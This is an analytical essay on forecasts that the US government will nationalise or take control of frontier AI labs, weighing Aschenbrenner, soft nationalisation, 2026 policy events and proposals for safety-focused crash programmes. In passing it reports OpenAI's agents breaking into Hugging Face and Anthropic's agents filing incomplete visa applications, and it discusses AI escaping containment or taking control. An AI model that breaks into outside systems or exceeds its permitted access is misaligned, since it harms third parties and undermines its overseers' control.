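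They considered three scenarios. In the first, which they thought most likely, researchers still had to make basic discoveries before reaching a runway to AGI. In the second, the field was already on the runway in 2020, and making existing models much larger would be enough. In the third, there was no runway, because AGI would arrive through one last discovery that cost almost nothing to apply to existing machines, so a huge budget would never become useful.

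Levin and Maas found the third scenario surprising, since the bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the largest physics experiments all needed large-scale engineering. But those projects are a biased sample, because governments paid for them once engineers could see a way to finish them. A list of completed megaprojects leaves out problems that never became suitable for one. The third scenario deserves more weight than they gave it, although the improvement from larger models since 2020 is evidence against it.

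The runway matters to the forecast because it could suddenly change how governments behave. As long as officials believe that no amount of money would produce AGI soon, they lose little by cooperating with a rival. Once they believe that enough money would, they will also suspect that the rival believes the same. Each government then has a reason to start first, even if neither wants AGI for conquest and both are unsure about the science. Levin and Maas compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each finds it safer not to.

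They suggested six signs that the runway is near. Researchers would have a list of problems whose solutions would together produce AGI, and a formula relating money, data and computing power to results. Progress would depend more on equipment than on rare talent, several approaches would be available in case one failed, and experiments would produce results quickly. Finally, companies and governments would start behaving as if they knew the runway was near.

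AI in 2026 meets some of these conditions well. Developers can estimate how much a model will improve with more computing power, they spend enormous sums on equipment, and they get fast feedback in fields such as coding and mathematics. AI meets the first condition least well, because researchers still disagree about what AGI is, let alone which problems remain.

The last sign, funding, has changed most. Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that the field was probably not on the runway because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. By the same reasoning, investors in 2026 are behaving as if the field is on the runway. They could be wrong, as DARPA was in the 1980s. If they are right, companies are sprinting in public while governments watch, which Levin and Maas did not allow for. They thought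 that if the field was already on the runway, governments had either failed to notice or begun sprinting in secret.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Levin and Maas loosely defined a sprint as a project ten to a hundred times larger than existing ones. They did not expect companies to attempt one because they thought it was effectively too expensive for the private sector. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks. In 2020, when GDP was about $21 trillion, that share would have been roughly $85 billion a year, which Levin and Maas gave as "something like" $80 billion. They put the F-35 fighter programme at about $16 billion a year over its life, and the computing needed to train GPT-3, then the most striking language model, at $12 million.

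American GDP is now between $31 trillion and $32 trillion, so the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% would be about $125 billion. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* gives the figure as about $100 billion, which would be right for an economy of $25 trillion. A Financial Times count after first-quarter earnings put the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 at about $725 billion, and later counts, such as Mukunda's $760 billion, are higher. Even $725 billion is 2.3% of GDP, almost six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. It averages $181 billion per company, so a typical company in the group plans to spend more in a year than the amount Levin and Maas thought only a few of the richest states could afford.

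The comparison overstates the companies' spending on frontier AI, because the $725 billion covers land, buildings, power equipment and computers around the world, including Amazon's warehouses and the machines that run search engines and ordinary cloud services. The total leaves out most salaries and electricity bills, however. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies, though some of the money pays for computers that they rent. About a sixth of the total would match 0.4% of GDP, and the share that goes to frontier AI, though hard to establish, is very probably larger.

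The new figures also make a state sprint look harder. If a sprint has to be at least ten times larger than the four companies' combined spending, the government would need more than $7 trillion a year, roughly the whole federal budget. A single company's AI spending would be a fairer baseline, but even then a sprint could cost more than $1 trillion a year. In 2020 the American government could have outspent every AI company with a small part of its defence budget. Now its main advantages are legal powers, land, electricity permits and intelligence agencies.

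Companies can fund frontier AI for now, but perhaps not indefinitely. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November and has promised to spend about $900 billion. Day is a fierce critic of companies that keep their models closed, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* also calls the offering the biggest in history. The sale raised about two-thirds of a year of Manhattan-scale spending, but it covered less than a tenth of the company's commitments. Customers, lenders and future investors will have to provide the rest.

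If they refused, a government project could begin as a rescue. Washington took large stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors after the financial crisis of 2008, and later sold them. Some people on the left want the state to seize the AI companies without bailing them out. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriation because he considers the companies' product a weapon of mass destruction. A bailout and a confiscation would have almost opposite motives, but either could produce state ownership even if companies were able to build the technology themselves.

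### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of the forecast in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. By his timetable, officials become frightened in 2026 or 2027 and start asking whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. Congress then provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

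Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, though he also thought that a government project was the only sane option and that it should start early. He considered protecting the research from China a sufficient reason, but he gave others. He argued that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that American courts, laws and military traditions have restrained power for centuries, whereas the special boards that AI companies designed for themselves collapsed when first tested. He thought that regulation might work if AI advanced slowly, but that in the year when AI started to improve itself, somebody would have to make life-or-death decisions every week on ambiguous evidence.

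He cited the Covid pandemic to show that governments can move quickly. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority seemed worried, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He also recalled how slowly Washington had acted on the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. These are good examples of officials ignoring a threat and then rushing to respond, but the pandemic supports a different kind of project from the one he predicted. In its crash programme for vaccines, the government worked through contracts. It bought doses in advance and helped companies to test and manufacture them, and the companies stayed separate and kept their products.

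Aschenbrenner thought the project could stop short of literal nationalisation. The government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, he suggested, or the state might form a joint venture with laboratories and cloud companies. He acknowledged that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. But Boeing and Lockheed Martin usually compete for contracts, so they are a weak model for a merged project. Their 2006 combination of their government rocket-launch businesses is closer to what he had in mind, though SpaceX later took much of that market.

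Aschenbrenner's flexibility about the form of the project makes his forecast more plausible but harder to check. A single laboratory under military guard would be easy to recognise, but several companies with large defence contracts would look much like the present. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that he invests in AI. He would gain if more people expected trillions of dollars in spending, although this doesn't make his forecast about governments wrong.

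### Milder and darker versions

Two months later, Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, argued that a consolidated Project was unlikely. The United States relies on private competition for innovation, and they thought taking over an industry this important would require a huge ideological shift. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were too closely tied to the rest of their businesses to detach easily. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to add control step by step as each new worry arose, a process they called soft nationalisation.

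They described thirteen sets of measures that officials might use. Milder measures included monitoring companies, requiring better cybersecurity and making companies vet their customers. Stronger ones included limiting large training runs, classifying research, restricting where key employees could work and buying shares in the companies. They thought the government would combine measures as needed and take over the companies only as a last resort.

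The most serious objection came from a reader named Akash, who thought Cheng and Katzke were treating AI as a normal technology. He argued that if officials became convinced that superintelligence would determine the future of civilisation, they would find ways around the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke answered that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that the government might want control only over weapons, cyber operations and sales to China. They also expected officials to take several years to become as worried as AI researchers, and to try milder measures in the meantime.

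Cheng and Katzke are more convincing about the next few years, and Akash may be right about a real emergency. But Cheng and Katzke write that the line between regulation and nationalisation will blur, and if every new rule counts as a step toward nationalisation, almost nothing could prove them wrong. Their model becomes a useful forecast only if someone specifies how much government control counts as nationalisation.

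*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has the government gain control gradually, but on a timeline as fast as Aschenbrenner's. In it, China centralises its AI research and then steals the leading American company's model. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and considers taking the company over, but doesn't. Eventually a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows how a company could remain privately owned and still lose the freedom to make its most important decision on its own.

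A month later, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) called this forecast the "US National Project". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects human extinction if companies or states build superintelligence without far better methods of controlling it. In their scenario, the American government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI, tries to stop other countries from advancing, and races to gain a decisive advantage. It might nationalise the companies, start its own laboratory, form a partnership or back one developer over the others.

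Barnett and Scher think the government may well do this and that it would be too dangerous. They list seven ways in which the project could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The race leads to war.
4. The computers or the methods turn out to be inadequate.
5. The developers lose control of the AI.
6. The AI works but gives no decisive advantage, for instance because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
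7. Someone uses the project to seize power at home, or political objections prevent the government from using it.

The project has to avoid all seven dangers. If it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each one, it would have only about a 21% chance of avoiding them all. These odds are illustrative, and the dangers are not independent. Reducing one can increase another, which makes the odds worse. For example, moving faster to stay ahead of China leaves less time to make the AI controllable.

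Barnett and Scher see the present arrangement, in which companies lead and the state does little, as untenable. They find it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI affects weapons and the balance of power. This is a good reason to expect more government involvement, but not to expect a national project in particular. They would prefer an international agreement to stop frontier AI development, which would also require extensive government control.

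Aschenbrenner wanted a government project and Barnett and Scher wanted to prevent one, so wishful thinking among supporters can't fully explain the forecast. But all three needed readers to believe that the present arrangement could not last, which may have made them too quick to dismiss the possibility that it would.

### Power and attention

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be militarily decisive and that superintelligence would make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Nobody has shown that AI can do this. A state seeking a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to prevent retaliation from submarines and mobile missiles, which means solving physical problems as well as intellectual ones. Still, the forecast could come true if officials merely believed in the advantage, as American leaders believed in a German bomb when they began the Manhattan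 Project.

The case for a single government project depends partly on how much a short lead matters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", The Business Times reports. If a lead of a few months were enough to dominate the world, the government would have to worry about the leading American company as well as China, which would strengthen the case for a single chain of command. Otherwise, the government can let several companies compete.

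President Trump has called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But candidates mostly talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Those concerns give a government much more reason to regulate or tax AI companies than to move their researchers to a military site.

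Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening events, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own or the discovery of foreign spies in a laboratory, might set off the Project. Such events have begun to happen. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in October prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI with hiding a recording device in an office the company used for confidential meetings. The charge is unproven, and the case does not involve China.

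Washington has so far responded in ordinary ways. Prosecutors brought a case, and on 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters. In *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak treats the task force mainly as a rebranding exercise. The arrest supports the claim that companies need the state's help against spies. But the state can vet employees and share intelligence without running the research, as it does with defence contractors.

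### Control without a project in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was the hardest test of whether the state prefers direct control. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law behind priority ratings for military orders, to make the company hand over its technology on the government's terms. Claw Times, relaying reporting by The Atlantic, describes the act as one of several legal tools the administration explored for directing or commandeering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American AI company to receive that designation, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026).

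The two measures were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic's models as too important for the company to withhold and the other as too risky for the Pentagon to buy. Both show that officials were willing to coerce an AI company, but the government did not take Anthropic over. It turned to OpenAI instead, which was far easier than a seizure would have been.

The Defense Production Act is also better suited to directing supplies than to running a laboratory. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the commentator jhallard finds that governments have generally used the act to redirect physical goods and factories, often by making the work profitable. Frontier laboratories increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, turbines and vast numbers of computers, so the act may cover more of their work than it once would have. But it gives the government no simple way to make researchers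 produce good ideas or to keep them from resigning. There is also a constitutional obstacle. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Buying the companies would be expensive. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at close to $4 trillion in June, more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. That figure includes SpaceX's rocket business but not Google. A government could lower the price by frightening investors first, but this would damage the industry it wanted to acquire.

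#### Restrictions on release

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the strongest evidence yet for soft nationalisation, since officials were controlling access to models that the two developers had built with private money and still owned. Cheng and Katzke had included limits on customers among their thirteen sets of measures.

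The rules behind such decisions are hard for outsiders to examine. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a new and largely confidential process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is voluntary, but a company that depends on the government for contracts, chip exports and permits may find it difficult to refuse. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot know how often companies have tried to refuse.

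#### The Accord and the Force

On 29 September Trump issued an executive order that adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, and signed the White House Accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the promises "morally binding", which means no court can enforce them.

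The Accord is weaker than regulation and far from a government project. The six companies agreed to supervise themselves, but not to share researchers, computers or models, and nothing in the Accord requires them to stop competing. One could still compare it to the voluntary merger in Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected earlier voluntary commitments to be the model for something larger.

Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days to write a report. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). Its three vice chairs are a senior Pentagon research official and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's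 personnel office. The task force is considering whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has cited risk management there and at the Federal Reserve as possible models. He told an interviewer that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's agents submitting incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The government told the company to help fix the affected systems and prevent it from happening again. Clayton's appointment points toward regulation, although his previous post was in intelligence.

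The White House is also gaining influence in less formal ways. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Aschenbrenner wanted government control because he trusted established checks and balances more than company boards, but informal pressure from a president bypasses both.

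#### Shares and votes

The government could also become a shareholder in AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake, and notes that Washington has already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the administration's interventions in companies as part of one evolving pattern. Kalash concludes that the nationalisation of AI has begun, if the term includes subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases. That definition is so broad that it would also mean American farming and aircraft manufacturing were nationalised long ago.

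The size of a stake matters less than the rights attached to it. A 5% holding without votes would give the public some of the profits but leave the executives in charge. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax that certain companies would pay in shares, with voting rights and board seats for a public fund. This could give the state effective ownership, though the main aim would be to spread wealth, not to win a military race. Adam Thierer opposes both ownership and far-reaching control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for political control. Such calls rarely lead to a government takeover of the industry.

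Executives at the AI companies are divided. Alex Karp of Palantir warned in March that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would invite nationalisation. Sam Altman said at about the same time that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. His doubt that the current arrangement will end carries some weight, because he was criticising it while holding one of the most powerful positions in it.

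### What would confirm or refute it

By early December 2026, the American government had not taken ownership of any frontier laboratory or merged any of them. It had used contracts, threats, informal pressure and control over releases. Soft nationalisation describes this better than Aschenbrenner's Project does, although the most public measures, the Accord and the testing framework, were voluntary. The premise that states will prefer direct control looks weakest, because officials have gained considerable influence without paying for the computers or taking the blame when a model fails.

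Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since he allowed until 2028. Strong confirmation would be a large appropriation for one AGI programme, a joint venture of the leading laboratories, or officials with the final say over which models the companies train. A bigger Pentagon contract would not be enough. If several listed companies are still training frontier models by their own choice and selling them to the public at the end of 2028, he will have been wrong. Slower AI progress than he expected would not excuse the error, because he gave dates for the technology as well as for the government project.

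A secret project would complicate this test. Levin and Maas thought such a project would at least produce persistent rumours, because AI researchers talk to one another across companies and countries. They advised watching for sudden nationalistic changes in research policy and unexplained government money going to private partners. The confidential testing process somewhat resembles such a policy change, but it concerns finished or nearly finished models, not a hidden effort to build one.

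The best evidence for soft nationalisation would be a case where a company wanted to train or release a model, the government forbade it, and the company had to obey. The state would then have real control, whoever owned the shares. The July restrictions come close to this. If they lapse and the Accord remains voluntary, this milder forecast will look wrong too.

Congress may soon give the government power over frontier AI development for the sake of safety. On 30 November Amodei asked for the government to have authority to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, and for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use their latest models to train new ones. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Aschenbrenner expected the state to take control mainly to win a race, although he wanted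 it to be able to use some of its lead to work on safety. Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would not slow AI down without an international agreement that included China. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei wants, government control would grow as they forecast, but not for the purpose they expected.

The Force's report is due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with Clayton's appointment. By then Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Several incoming leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. That Congress could greatly expand the government's power over frontier AI, but it is unlikely to give Trump trillions of dollars to build it.

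## When "Manhattan Project" means security or safety

A government could take control of frontier AI without wanting faster progress. Some people who invoke the Manhattan Project care more about its security than about the bomb, and they want the state to guard AI research and models against spies. Others call for an effort of the same size to make advanced AI controllable. The history also appeals to people who distrust crash programmes, because some of the physicists who started the bomb project spent years trying to restrain what came of it.

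### Guarding the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast a government AGI project, also made the best-known case for the security meaning in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on safety at OpenAI as a member of its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024).

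Aschenbrenner points out that a finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies the file gets the result of all the money and talent that went into training it, as if the Nazis had received an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. In this respect AI is harder to protect than the bomb was. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and factories, whereas a thief with stolen weights needs only enough computers to run them.

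In 2024 he thought it was more urgent to protect algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training work better. He estimated that they could be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power. American export controls, by comparison, had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. Thousands of employees knew these techniques, and a rival could hire one of them. Still, he thought the secrets could be protected, because only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. Wall Street trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

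Aschenbrenner's evidence that the companies were careless is fairly good. He cites the indictment of a Google engineer who allegedly copied AI code into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. By Aschenbrenner's reading, Google DeepMind rated its own protection of model weights at level 0 on a scale where level 4 might stop the most capable states.

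Aschenbrenner's proposed remedy resembles a modern Los Alamos. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and defended as well as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, undergo intense vetting and regular integrity tests, and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Running any code would require approval from several people, and the National Security Agency would keep testing the defences by trying to break in. Aschenbrenner believes that companies could stop ordinary commercial espionage by themselves but that only the government could resist an all-out Chinese effort, partly because only the government can threaten leakers with prison. His own examples of successful spying weaken this point a little, since they include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

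A project of this kind would slow research, at least at first. Aschenbrenner answers that a single company can't accept a 10% slowdown while its competitors carry on, but the country would gain if every company accepted one, because it would keep most of its lead instead of having it stolen. This is a sound argument for a common rule. But 10% is only an illustration, and the measures on his list would probably slow research much more. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to withstand a state would greatly slow all research, including safety research. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly to gain time for safety.

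The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that during the Manhattan Project, the Army had not told workers at Oak Ridge what their uranium was for, so they were handling it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Once officers let him explain the danger, the engineers redesigned the plant. An AI company that keeps its teams from sharing information could likewise make it harder for anyone to notice that a model is dangerous.

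Isolated data centres are also meant to keep an uncontrolled AI from getting out. Aschenbrenner wrote less about this than about espionage, but it looks more important now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Those models did damage outside the company without anyone stealing them.

### What leaked anyway

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a less encouraging lesson from the same history. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how much the Soviet Union learned. In 1944 the head of its atomic programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. In September 1941 a spy had sent Moscow a summary of a British report from that July on the feasibility of a bomb. The idea of using plutonium took longer to arrive. American scientists isolated the element in early 1941, and Soviet scientists learned in March 1943 that reactors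 could make it for bombs.

Ord estimates from this record that key ideas would leak within two months to two years even from a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's. He uses the estimate to argue against building more powerful AI systems first and working on safety just before they reach general intelligence. Rivals would be so close behind by then that there would be hardly any time for safety, so he argues that the work has to start now. Aschenbrenner was counting on a lead of one to two years, long enough to spend perhaps six extra months on safety at the critical point. He might get that lead at the slow end of Ord's range, but not at the fast end.

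Ord grants that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages. It had built its spy networks before the war, many educated people in Britain and America sympathised with communism, and its spies could tell themselves they were helping an ally against Hitler. China has less ideological appeal to American engineers. Ord still guesses that spying will stay effective, and he thinks a company in peacetime will find it harder to keep secrets than a wartime army did.

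Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. The most valuable secret was that a bomb was possible, and the United States revealed it at Hiroshima, after which the Soviet government greatly expanded its programme. An AI company similarly reveals what is possible whenever it releases a product.

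Aschenbrenner's best historical example of successful secrecy concerns graphite. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got a wrong result when he measured graphite. With no American figures to check against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed their project. But according to Ord, Soviet scientists openly published their own work on graphite and heavy water, and the countries that could have used it apparently failed to notice. Germany never committed the resources for a bomb in any case. Fermi's silence may have helped, but it can hardly have mattered as much as Aschenbrenner claims.

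Security can't stop a rival from having the same idea. After news of nuclear fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the best Chinese models are only a few months behind, but nobody has shown that theft is the main reason. Four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, DeepSeek published its own method for training one. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI can't keep those answers secret while selling them to the public.

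### What secrecy did to the government

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that secrecy left American leaders planning for the bomb without basic facts about it. A January 1946 war plan assumed that the Air Force could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Officials had also given little thought to controlling the weapon after the war, largely because hardly any of them knew it existed before Hiroshima.

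Some scientists warned that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, and they were closer to the truth than General Groves, even though he had far more access to secret information. The public was confused too. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

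Zaidi and Dafoe conclude, in Hatz's summary, that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation requires. Secrecy is also a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's faith in constitutional checks, because judges and legislators can't check a programme they know almost nothing about.

A government could reduce the damage from secrecy by guarding model weights and training methods while publishing what models can do, how they failed in tests and who decides on their release. Groves attempted something similar in August 1945 with the Smyth Report, a public account of the project that described how reactors worked but left out the design of the plutonium bomb. The report still gave away a little, because its first edition mentioned a technical problem with reactors that the second left out, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the problem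 must be important.

### A crash programme for safety

The safety meaning became popular within a few weeks in 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned that AI might take control from people. On 6 May, Leslie (2023) subtitled *Better Call Geoff* "Why We Need a Manhattan Project For AI Safety". Two days later, the economist Samuel Hammond published an essay in Politico with almost the same headline. On 18 May, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would have the urgency of the Manhattan Project but bring the best minds together to make AI safe instead of building a weapon.

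Hammond (2023) gave the most detailed version in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. Under this proposal, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules. The government would own highly secure data centres, cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to train and test risky models. An office of the Energy Department would probably oversee the data centres. Academic scientists would get access to large models to study how the models worked. The government would also have a computing platform on which to train advanced models for its own use.

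Because of that last item, the project would have advanced capabilities as well as safety, and the secure data centres could have done so too. Hammond was open about this. He considered a pause in AI development unrealistic and wanted the most dangerous work to continue somewhere safer. In their recorded conversation, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, Wright and Hammond (2023) discussed letting people build a thousand add-ons for GPT-4, then the leading model, but not for its successor.

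His urgency came partly from forecasts. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a blog post in which he quotes his essay, says that forecasters on the website Metaculus had in two years moved their date for a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026. If time is that short, a crash programme makes sense, but there is also little time for one. Groves took almost three years even though the basic physics was already known.

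The hardest question for all these proposals is whether money can buy safety as it bought fissile material. Ord separates work that needs "insight" from "grind", which a government can buy with cash and ordinary labour. Research of every kind took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and the supply of first-rate scientists was limited no matter how much they were paid. Much of AI safety still seems to need insight, because researchers can't yet say exactly what they would have to build. But some of it is grind, such as testing models and securing data centres. The field was also so small in 2023 that a large budget would have changed it.

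#### Hogarth's island and the "CERN for AI"

The field's small size alarmed the investor Ian Hogarth. Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* reprints his April 2023 Financial Times essay, which appeared a few weeks before Hammond's. He had counted fewer than 100 people working on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, at the leading laboratories in 2021. They made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI.

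The "Island" that Hogarth imagined resembles Los Alamos, though he did not ask for a Manhattan Project. Experts trying to build what he called God-like AI would work in one extremely secure facility with no outside connections. Every other attempt would be illegal, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only once it was provably safe. This would be a capabilities project too, and the only one in the world. Hogarth offered the Island as a thought experiment, so it is unfair to expect a budget, but the standard of proof is a problem. He recalls that physicists could show before the 1945 test that a bomb was almost certain not to ignite the atmosphere, whereas nobody understood language models well enough to give such an assurance. Without one, the Island might never release anything.

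He cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of dangerous research, and wanted a practical plan to turn the AI companies into a similar organisation. But CERN has never had a monopoly, and any country that can afford a particle accelerator may build one. In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis more openly proposed a monopoly. Under their plan, only a multinational consortium could develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else.

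Others use "CERN for AI" to mean almost the opposite. In February 2025 the European Commission applied the comparison to a partnership that would spend €20 billion on huge computing centres where European companies and scientists could train very large models. The partnership would be open to many users and would add to the race Hogarth wanted to stop. Demis Hassabis's "CERN for AGI" falls somewhere between the two.

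Chessen and Martell's Apollo programme for AGI included safety research, but only as one of seven aims. The Moon landing is an awkward model for safety alone, because safety has no such clear moment of success. An AI that has behaved well so far may still behave badly later.

After the congressional commission asked for an AGI project in November 2024, some safety advocates tried to redirect the idea. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal agreed with the commission that a Manhattan Project was needed, and asked President Trump to fund many lines of alignment research at once. This approach had served the original project well. Groves funded uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel, with several ways of enriching uranium, because nobody knew which would work. But the article also promised that the project would preserve American technological supremacy. It combined two aims that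 Poneman had distinguished a month before the commission's report, when he observed that people wanted a Manhattan Project either to advance AI or to constrain it.

### The objections to a Manhattan Project for safety

Joon Baek, a software engineer and youth adviser to the OECD, objected to all such slogans in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He argued that the comparison assumes a government can act alone, when it has no monopoly on AI. By his figures, Google alone had spent about $200 billion on AI research in a decade, more than six times the cost of the Manhattan Project. He added that anyone with adequate skills could adapt an open model. He also feared that officials would copy the secrecy of the nuclear age and leave out young people and minorities, who would have to live with the result.

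Baek is right that a national programme can't control models that people have already downloaded. His case for including young people is weaker than it could be, because it relies on surveys showing that many of them use and trust AI, which doesn't make them experts. A better reason is that they deserve a say in decisions that will affect most of their lives. The objection that government would be acting alone applies only partly to Hammond's plan, which depended on the companies and gave academics a role. The plan offers less to people outside both groups, because executives would have shared their plans in confidence and the public would not have learned about them.

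Another objection is that a slogan about a weapon encourages a race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his talk of national survival helps create the dangerous world it claims only to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because they treated them as threats to the nation, and so relied on military force and deterrence. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will compete whatever Americans call their programme, and that a country only a month or two ahead will have no room to be careful. Advocates of the safety meaning can say, as Hammond did, that they want to end the competition between companies.

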